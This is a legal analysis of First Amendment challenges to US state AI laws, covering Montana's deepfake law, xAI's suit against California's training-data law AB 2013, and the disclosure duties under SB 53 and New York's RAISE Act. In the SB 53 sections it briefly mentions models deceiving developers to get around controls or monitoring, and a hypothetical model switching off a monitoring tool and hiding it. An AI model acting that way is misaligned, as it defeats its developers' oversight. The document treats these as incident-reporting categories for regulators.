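Montana's 2025 law on election deepfakes is an example of a state regulating a message. Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by the former legislator Dan Bartel, sent out flyers attacking state legislators' voting records. The committee had used AI to add pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins to the legislators' photographs, as symbols of bills they had supported, according to *HLLI Sues Montana Over Restrictions on Political Speech Featuring AI-Generated Images* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the committee. Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation. The committee and Bartel sued in May 2026.

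Just before the August hearing on an injunction, the commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* that the state was trying to avoid a ruling. The court held that his promise did not end the case, and it granted a preliminary injunction on September 16. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the court found that the law restricted speech based on both content and viewpoint, so it applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest.

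The court also ruled that the other conditions for an injunction favour the plaintiff once there is a serious First Amendment question. This is more generous to plaintiffs than the Eighth Circuit's approach in *Kohls v. Ellison*. But Montana can still enforce the law against everyone except the committee and Bartel, because in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited injunctions that go further than the plaintiffs need.

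Other courts have reached the same result in final judgments. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down a California law that let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court judge applied strict scrutiny because the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. Satirists could avoid liability by labelling their work, but Mendez found that the law both censored and compelled speech and was not the least restrictive way to protect elections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or changing how people vote, according to The Washington Times (2026). She also applied strict scrutiny because the law discriminated by content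 and speaker.

These rulings are a poor guide to how courts would treat a shutdown duty or a rule on weight security, since neither depends on any message. They are more relevant to a rule on biological weapons, but the reasons the laws failed would not easily apply to it. Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, and a candidate can answer a misleading flyer with her own before the vote, but publishing a reply to a working recipe for a pathogen would not stop anyone from using it.

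## Compelled disclosure and the case over California's training-data law

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from punishing a driver who had covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his number plate. Companies must still disclose many facts they would rather withhold, such as the saturated fat in a biscuit or the side effects of a drug, and courts have upheld most of these rules. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), the same disclosure duty can be much more likely to survive in court under one legal standard than another. California's training-data law, AB 2013, is an early test of which standard applies to such duties.

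### Three questions and three tests

A court first asks whether the required statement is commercial speech. The Supreme Court usually defines this as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, like an advertisement, though lower courts often read the category more broadly. If the statement is not commercial, strict scrutiny normally applies, even if it is purely factual. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court struck down the requirement, noting that the state could publish the figures itself.

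If the statement is commercial, the court asks whether it is purely factual and uncontroversial. If it fails either condition, the court usually applies the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In that case, New York had banned electric utilities from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial aim but struck down the ban because it also covered advertising for efficient devices such as heat pumps.

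Courts generally apply the more lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) to required statements that are factual and uncontroversial. An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose the possible costs. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because such speech informs consumers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a relevant fact.

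Even then, the court asks whether the disclosure is unjustified or unduly burdensome. In *American Beverage v. San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that would have filled 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that a smaller warning would not work.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The statement is not commercial speech | A compelling aim and a law narrowly tailored to it |
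| *Central Hudson* | The statement is commercial but not purely factual and uncontroversial (some judges apply it to all commercial speech) | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without being more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The statement is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no unjustified or undue burden |

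The Supreme Court explained in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) that the last element of the *Central Hudson* test requires only a reasonable fit between a law's goal and its means.

If a state required a chatbot company to print the cutoff date of its training data on its sign-up page, the rule would probably survive the lenient test, because the date is a short fact about a product. A 200-word warning required at the start of every answer might be just as factual, but it would bury the answer and probably be unduly burdensome. A rule requiring the company to publish its views on whether chatbots should discuss abortion would face strict scrutiny, because it would compel an opinion on a public controversy.

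### How the lenient test narrowed

Until 2018, courts usually reviewed laws requiring businesses to disclose facts under *Zauderer*. That began to change with *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a challenge to a California law about centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The law required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centre's own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

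In *NIFLA*, unlicensed centres had to disclose only that they had no medical licence. Although this was true and hard to dispute, the Court found the requirement too burdensome. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. But the Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, so both sides in the AI litigation can quote the decision.

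The Ninth Circuit first read the decision narrowly. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), it let Berkeley require phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines on radio-frequency exposure. People disagreed about whether the radiation was dangerous, but the court said the notice did not make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy".

Later panels found that a scientific dispute could make a required warning controversial. California requires warnings about chemicals that it lists as causing cancer. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking new lawsuits to enforce that requirement for acrylamide, which forms when people roast coffee or fry potatoes. In 2023 it rejected the warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, which a World Health Organization agency calls a probable carcinogen but the US Environmental Protection Agency does not.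 The glyphosate warning also failed intermediate scrutiny. It would have made sellers repeat one side's conclusion, unlike Berkeley's notice, which accurately described federal guidelines.

Two rulings in 2024 narrowed the category of commercial speech, so *Zauderer* did not apply. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit said that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but that the reports would also reveal the company's opinions on fraught political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and held that the reporting requirement probably failed.

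*NetChoice v. Bonta* was an earlier round of the litigation over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which required online businesses to write reports on the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny because the requirement made companies "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. Companies had to give the reports only to the Attorney General, and only on request, so keeping a report from the public does not guarantee less demanding review.

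Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may, without saying so, be warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of disclosures that simply tell users how it works. This distinction fits the acrylamide and glyphosate warnings but not the phone notice, which survived even though it plainly suggested a danger. A company is in a stronger position when it must form or repeat a contested opinion than when it must report something it can look up in its own records, and this difference seems to matter as much as whether the disclosure suggests harm.

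### How far *Zauderer* reaches

Courts disagree about when *Zauderer*'s lenient test applies, even to uncontroversial facts. On the broadest view, *Zauderer* governs laws that compel commercial speech, while *Central Hudson* governs laws that restrict it. Courts have applied *Zauderer* on this basis to country-of-origin labels on meat and to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, though neither requirement corrected a misleading advertisement. The Ninth Circuit adopted this view in *CTIA*.

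Other courts treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, and some don't decide whether it applies if the law survives intermediate scrutiny, the stricter *Central Hudson* test. The Ninth Circuit did this in August 2025 in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. An Oregon law required drug companies to report how they set their prices, and the state published the reports, except for trade secrets. The panel held that product-specific economic information about drugs on sale was commercial speech, even though the reports did not propose a sale. It found that the law met intermediate scrutiny and left open whether *Zauderer* applied.

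The narrowest view confines *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising, the only setting in which the Supreme Court has squarely used it to uphold a law. Few judges hold this view, but companies challenging disclosure laws argue for it forcefully. xAI's lawyers Burnham, Mehes, Nickas and colleagues (2026) do so in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, which supports the drug companies' request that the Supreme Court overturn *Stolfi*. They also argue that even *Central Hudson* is the wrong test for a company that is not speaking at all. They write that its lower standard has only ever applied to restrictions on advertising and similar speech, so forcing a silent company to talk should trigger strict scrutiny.

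They argue that if Oregon had banned drug companies from explaining their prices to the public, a court would surely have applied strict scrutiny, so a duty to explain them should get the same. *Zauderer* weakens this comparison because it treats bans and disclosure duties differently. The Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because it informs buyers, and a disclosure duty gives them more information, whereas a ban withholds it.

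### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, California's training-data law, in September 2024. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, or substantially modifies one, if the system or modification was released in 2022 or later. The law sets no minimum size and covers free systems. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or only for flying aircraft, and defence systems offered only to a federal body.

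The developer's summary must cover twelve topics. Some concern where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes material under copyright, trademark or patent. Others concern its content: the number and types of data points, any personal information or aggregate consumer information, and any synthetic (computer-generated) data. The rest cover how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned them, when it collected them and when it first used them.

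AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

The summaries published so far are broad. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a starting date of around 2018. xAI's summary also describes general categories. Such short summaries help California argue that the law imposes little burden, since a company can write one in a day. But they weaken the state's claim that the law helps people choose between products, because a shopper learns little from being told that two chatbots were both trained on the public internet.

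### The suit and Judge Bernal's order

xAI sued in federal court in Los Angeles on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's xAI sues to block AI training disclosure law* (2026). Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", in words quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Besides the speech and vagueness claims, it argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. It challenged the law only as applied to itself.

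Judge Bernal began his March 2026 order by considering whether the required disclosures are commercial speech. He relied on *Stolfi* and other Ninth Circuit cases, under which a disclosure is commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. He found that AB 2013's summaries meet this test because they help the public choose between companies' models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might check whether a model was trained on medical data.

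xAI replied that the law's real purpose was political. Its evidence was a passage in a legislative analysis about exposing data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and it argued that California wanted to change what Grok says by shaming xAI over what Grok learned from. Bernal noted that the passage came from a union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator, and that nothing in the law asks about bias. Some people may pick a chatbot for its politics, he wrote, but consumers are entitled to do that.

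He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as the *Zauderer* test requires. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead because the Supreme Court had so rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

Under that test, Bernal found xAI's main argument weak. The company had said it was unclear whether the information had any value to consumers, and he answered that it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use it. But he thought evidence might yet show that the summaries were of limited use or that the law was more extensive than necessary. He wrote that "consumer curiosity" alone would generally not be a substantial interest, and that whether California had more than that "remains to be seen". He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, so he refused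 the injunction. He also criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

Each side can attack one step in this reasoning. The choice of *Central Hudson* is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, which binds trial judges in California and held that *Zauderer* can apply even when a required disclosure is not meant to prevent deception. A judge can safely start with the stricter test if the law passes it, as the *Stolfi* panel did, but Bernal did not find that AB 2013 passed.

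Bernal also counted the thin record against xAI. But *Central Hudson* puts the burden of justification on the government, and the Supreme Court said in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that burdens at the preliminary-injunction stage track those at trial. If nobody yet knows whether the law fits its aim, that uncertainty should arguably count against California.

### The appeal

xAI attacked that second step in its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit in May. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted in the trial court, and that Bernal had relied on speculation that the state might someday prove more. It asked for strict scrutiny. In a reply in September it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to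 collect.

California's brief describes the summaries as factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and find out where their limits or biases might come from. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state says that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency and that xAI has not named a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The broad summaries from two companies already online support the state's trade-secret argument.

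The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually litigates against government limits on speech, took California's side. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute supports relaxed review for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and it sees no sign that California's law unduly burdens xAI's speech. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it asks the court to uphold only the part of the order that refuses an injunction on the First Amendment claim.

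Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, filed the most detailed response to xAI, together with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief points out that when xAI quoted the Supreme Court's definition of commercial speech as a proposal to trade, it left out the word "usually" before "defined", which leaves room for other kinds of commercial speech. xAI also argued that the disclosures cannot be commercial speech because it has no economic reason to make them. The brief responds that no tobacco company has an economic reason to print a health warning, and that people need disclosure laws precisely when a seller would rather not disclose.

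The brief compares the summary to a list of ingredients and notes that xAI's own lawyer drew the same comparison at a hearing in February, while arguing that its data were trade secrets. The comparison is imperfect because two of AB 2013's topics concern purpose, which a food label does not have to explain. Developers must state how the datasets serve the system's aims and why they cleaned the data. These topics come closest to the reports in *X Corp.*, which had to cover reasons as well as rules. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that developers' reasons for cleaning data are not controversial. That is true when a developer removes duplicates or broken files, but less obviously true when it removes pages it considers racist or, in Musk's term, "woke".

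The brief argues that "bias" has a technical meaning. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will be wrong about Sundays, but that error isn't a political opinion. However, the brief also cites a legislative analysis that lists reducing bias among the law's benefits, which gives some support to xAI's argument about the law's purpose. California has a stronger argument in the law's text, which requires no judgment about technical or political bias.

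At the argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI had raised that question in its Supreme Court brief. Consumers would like to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, whether Apple's suppliers obey labour laws, and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. Burnham and colleagues argue that if a buyer's interest both makes a fact commercial and justifies forcing a company to reveal it, the state could demand any fact about a company. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the Ninth Circuit rules, and AB 2013 stays in force meanwhile.

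### An answer from the climate cases

Nine days before the argument, another Ninth Circuit panel had partly answered Forrest's question in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2) and, starting in 2027, from sources they do not own or control (Scope 3), such as suppliers and customers (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). SB 261 requires companies to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

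The panel treated these duties differently, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Reports on a company's own emissions and purchased energy are commercial speech because they state facts about its operations and matter to investors. Requiring them probably passes intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies found that such reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Scope 3 reports concern too many other people's conduct to count as commercial speech, and requiring them probably fails strict scrutiny. SB 261 is probably entirely invalid because it requires subjective assessments of a contested policy question.

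*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, published in the newsletter Part of the Appeal after *Stolfi*, summarised Ninth Circuit law as applying strict scrutiny to government reporting duties only if they require a political or ideological statement. That summary is out of date after *Sanchez*, under which a duty to report carbon emissions from a supplier's lorries faces strict scrutiny even though the information is factual.

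The decision helps California defend AB 2013, because a developer's choice of training data is part of its own operations and the summaries concern a product it offers. It also gives the state a principled reply to some of xAI's examples, since the labour practices of Apple's suppliers closely resemble Scope 3 emissions. AB 2013 may be hardest to defend when applied to data that a developer licensed from a vendor. If the summary had to report when and how the vendor collected the data, the developer could argue that it was reporting on somebody else's conduct. California would also struggle to produce evidence comparable to the emissions studies, because AB 2013 has been in force for less than a year. *Stolfi* suggests the state may not need such evidence, as that panel upheld Oregon's law without empirical proof that price reports lower prices.

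In *Sanchez*, as in *Stolfi*, the court declined to decide whether *Zauderer* applied. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the majority opinion in *Sanchez*, had written separately in the 2019 sugary-drinks case to argue that *Zauderer* should cover only false, deceptive or misleading speech. The court may therefore have left the question open because its judges disagree.

### What a ruling under each test would mean

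If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer*, AB 2013 should survive easily, and legislatures could require disclosure of other plain facts about AI products with little evidence that it will do much good. Such a ruling would also directly help the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a federal bill described by Sokhansanj and Arnold that would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on training data for high-impact models. Duties to predict or evaluate harm would still be open to challenge, because the acrylamide and glyphosate cases limit what counts as uncontroversial.

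Under *Central Hudson*, a state would have to connect the disclosures it requires to a useful purpose. Disclosing whether a dataset contains personal information matters to anyone worried about privacy, but a requirement to disclose when a developer first used the dataset is harder to justify. Courts could therefore uphold some disclosure requirements and block others, depending heavily on the reasons the legislature had recorded. A victory for California on these terms could still trouble other states, which is why *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, from the AI news site Transformer, warns that the case could upend disclosure rules even if the company, now called SpaceXAI, loses.

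AB 2013 would probably fail strict scrutiny as applied to xAI. California would struggle to show that requiring a list of data sources is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, because it could instead test the finished products and publish the results. LawAI, the research institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, says that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* would call into question many AI transparency rules, including those in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and potentially disclosure duties in finance and environmental law. Familiar food and safety labels would be less vulnerable to challenge than newer disclosure duties because of the assurance in *NIFLA*.

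The panel has limited freedom to go that far because three-judge panels must follow the circuit's earlier published decisions. Those decisions make it hard to confine *Zauderer* to deception (*CTIA*) or commercial speech to advertising (*Stolfi* and *Sanchez*). The judges could also avoid the larger questions by agreeing with Bernal that the record is too thin for an injunction. The dispute over tests would then return after the parties had gathered evidence.

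The Supreme Court is not bound by any of those cases. In their petition against *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug companies ask the Court to decide whether a reporting duty is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and survives it, whenever it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). On June 22 the Court invited the federal government to give its views. Morgan (2026), who works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that advocates for business, notes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that the Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term, out of thousands of petitions. The invitation shows that the justices are considering the case, but they have not agreed to hear it. If they take it and side with the drug companies, California could have to defend AB 2013 again under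 a harder test, even if it wins in the Ninth Circuit.

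## Whether safety frameworks, risk reports and incident reports can be required

SB 53 requires developers to disclose what might go wrong with their models and what they plan to do about it, while California's training-data law requires them to disclose what went into the models. The difference matters because in *Sanchez* the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own emissions but not the risks that climate change poses to them. Some of SB 53's duties resemble the emissions reports and others the climate-risk reports, so a court would probably judge them separately.

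### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Under the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish on its website a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

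Developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state seven plain facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years.

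A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports to the office are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents each year.

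The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

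Late amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer therefore does not have to report a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports and defines catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster note. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Large developers must also file a statement with their contact details and, if privately held, information about their owners. They pay a share of the department's costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains.

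### The argument from *Sanchez* and *X Corp.*

A challenger would start with SB 261, California's climate-risk law. The Ninth Circuit objected that it made companies predict uncertain events, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their business plans. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the court thought the law compelled value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject within a state-prescribed framework.

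An assessment of catastrophic risk is also a prediction. A developer might have to judge whether its model would let a beginner make a biological weapon, when nobody has yet made one that way. California defines which risks count as catastrophic, down to the number of casualties and the amount of damage. A company must organise its public account around the state's list even if it thinks that discrimination or job losses are the real danger, or that the idea of models escaping human control is far-fetched.

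The reports blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta* likewise followed the state's categories, which included extremism and foreign political interference, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, also blocked a law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of books they sold to schools. The ratings concerned the sellers' own products, but the court did not treat them as facts, because each one required the seller to weigh several factors against community standards. A developer would make the same argument about deciding which risks are "foreseeable and material".

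If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why no less restrictive measure would achieve its goal. In *Sanchez*, the court thought the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Encouraging voluntary disclosure seems less suitable for AI, because the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily when the legislature passed SB 53. The legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, but California would need evidence of those gaps. The legislature's findings cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which sets out principles for lawmakers but endorses no particular bill.

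The second suggestion should worry the industry more. The direct alternative to requiring safety reports is requiring developers to make their models safe, which is roughly what SB 1047 would have done. A developer that defeated SB 53 on this ground would have helped make the case for a stricter law.

### The reply that developers describe their own policies

SB 53's defenders can rely on the word "approaches", because the law has each company describe its own practices. It sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, prescribes no test, and does not require developers to agree that their models are dangerous. The court in *X Corp.* accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech. According to WilmerHale, the *Sanchez* majority upheld the duty to report a company's own emissions and stressed that nobody had to accept blame or endorse California's climate policy. SB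 53 does not require developers to accept blame or endorse a state policy either.

The disclosures SB 53 requires also differ from disclosures about hate speech because they concern what a product can do. A developer can test whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software, but judging whether a post is racist depends partly on moral and political views. SB 53 lets a developer report that its tests found little danger, whereas the glyphosate warning made sellers repeat one agency's contested conclusion.

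The strength of this reply depends on how much freedom developers have over what they publish. Suppose a company publishes a single page saying that it considers loss of control impossible and therefore sets no threshold for it. If the Attorney General accepts the page, the company has voiced only its own opinion, though the public has learned little about safety. If the Attorney General sues because the page is not a "compliant document", the state is insisting that the company take seriously a risk it rejects, and the company's speech claim becomes much stronger. Even if developers are free to give a dismissive answer, a court may still apply strict scrutiny, as the court did in *X Corp.*, where the platforms could have answered that their terms did not define a category.

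New York could weaken its position if the Department of Financial Services, which has broad authority to make rules according to Davis Wright Tremaine, required developers to estimate the probability of each catastrophe on a standard form. That requirement would resemble SB 261 more than anything in the statute does. However, a challenge in New York would go to the Second Circuit, which need not follow *Sanchez*. In 2009 that court applied *Zauderer* and upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts, although the city was not correcting deceptive advertising.

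SB 53 also limits what developers say by choice. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk extends beyond advertisements and the required documents, so it could cover a chief executive's remarks in an interview. The state can punish fraud in selling a product, but it has less power over false statements in public debate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and falsity alone did not remove the speaker's protection. In the discussion under *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one commenter argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid the subject in podcasts and blog posts. Another replied that companies can't avoid it entirely because the law requires them to report on it. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes the ban easier to defend, and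 limiting the ban to the required documents and marketing would help further.

### Reports that only the government sees

Lawyers usually think a requirement to report confidentially to the government is easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish. Most compelled-speech cases concern a speaker forced to convey an unwelcome message to an audience, or a government that uses private speakers to steer public debate. Neither happens when the only reader is an official. Governments also need information to govern, and they already collect it through documents such as tax returns, which few people would consider compelled opinions. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court declined to decide whether the commission could make the holdings public,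 because it had not yet done so.

However, the risk reports in the 2024 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were subject to strict scrutiny even though they were confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities tell the state who their major donors were. The state had promised to keep the forms confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online, and its investigators had hardly used them. That case concerned freedom of association, which a corporate safety report does not threaten in the same way. The case still suggests that the Office of Emergency Services should keep the safety reports secure and be able to show that it reads them.

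California can reasonably distinguish SB 53 from the law in *NetChoice*, which the court said made businesses act as the state's censors by requiring them to assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content. Most of the catastrophes SB 53 covers do not depend on anyone reading objectionable material. Weapons advice is closer to *NetChoice* because it is content, although SB 53 excludes information already available in much the same form elsewhere. A summary about internal use may also concern a model that nobody can buy, so California would struggle to defend the requirement as a regulation of commercial speech and would have to rely on the report's confidentiality.

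Of the three requirements, incident reporting has the best-established counterparts in other industries. Drug companies have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a serious and unexpected side effect. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately and file a written report within 10 days. These duties mostly concern events that have already happened. Courts seldom hear free-speech challenges to them, and their long acceptance is some evidence that they are constitutional, even without a direct ruling.

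Under the drug rules, a company that reports a side effect does not thereby admit that its drug was the cause. SB 53 has no such protection, and it requires the developer to give reasons why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Those reasons are mostly a matter of record when someone is injured after a theft of model weights, but they are harder to give when a model may have acted deceptively. If an engineer finds that a model has switched off a monitoring tool and hidden the fact, the developer must decide whether this was deception or a bug, and whether it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In New York, the developer has 72 hours to report. A clause stating that a report is not an admission of fault or danger would make the duty fairer and easier to defend.

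Securities disclosure rules are the closest parallel to SB 53's requirement for public risk reports. Public companies must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports, which requires prediction and judgment. They must also disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding it is material. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court listed information about securities among the communications that the government regulates without offending the First Amendment. But people read securities filings to decide whether to invest, while SB 53 aims to protect the public at large.

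Even in securities rules, there are limits on what the government can make companies say. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the government could not make companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a label concerning minerals that might finance armed groups in Congo. The court left most of the reporting rule in place. A developer could likewise object to having to call its model a catastrophic risk, but might have no good objection to having to describe how it tested the model.

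### SB 53 measured against the drafting advice

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect disclosures to products and how companies develop or use them, and not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. SB 53 follows this advice unevenly.

| Duty | Recipient | Facts or judgments | Tie to a product | Likely review and prospects |
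|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, uses and similar items | The public | Facts | Direct | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny; very likely valid |
| Safety framework | The public | The company's policies, with some judgments | Fairly close, though it covers internal use | Probably intermediate scrutiny; probably valid |
| Summaries of risk assessments at release | The public | Test results and predictions | Direct | Strict scrutiny is a serious possibility; uncertain |
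| Summaries of risks from internal use | The state | Mostly predictions | Weak | Unsettled; confidentiality helps |
| Incident reports | The state | Mostly facts | Close | Probably lenient review; very likely valid |

These forecasts assume that courts keep something like the present tests. xAI's lawyers want strict scrutiny whenever a state makes a company speak when it would otherwise stay silent. Under that standard, a state would need a compelling justification even for requiring a company to disclose a release date.

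The summaries of risk assessments depart furthest from the advice, because developers must make judgments about a category that the state defined. A legislature could instead require developers to publish which tests they ran, who ran them, the results and the safeguards they added, and let each company decide which severe risks to discuss. That requirement would be more likely to survive a court challenge but would be less informative. Most readers learn nothing from a list of test scores unless somebody explains what the scores mean for safety, and the developer is usually in the best position to do so.

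An easier way for California to strengthen the link between safety frameworks and products would be to revise the legislature's findings, which focus on public trust and public safety and mention consumers once. A hospital choosing a model has a practical interest in how the model's developer prevents cyberattacks. Investors also have an interest, since a catastrophe could ruin the company, and the *Sanchez* majority compared emissions reports to product warnings for capital markets. Findings that explained these interests would make it easier to treat the frameworks as commercial speech, but the findings would still need support in the record. In *Sanchez*, the court rejected California's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone.

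If a court struck down the requirement for risk summaries, the rest of SB 53 would probably survive, because the act declares its provisions severable and each duty can operate without the others. California's emissions law is less secure, because the trial court must still decide whether the duty to report a company's own emissions can remain in force without the duty to report those of its suppliers and customers.

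### Why no developer seems to have sued

No free-speech challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have reached a court by early December 2026. The RAISE Act, New York's law, takes effect only in January 2027. Illinois has enacted SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but that law's core duties start in 2028, so a suit there might be premature.

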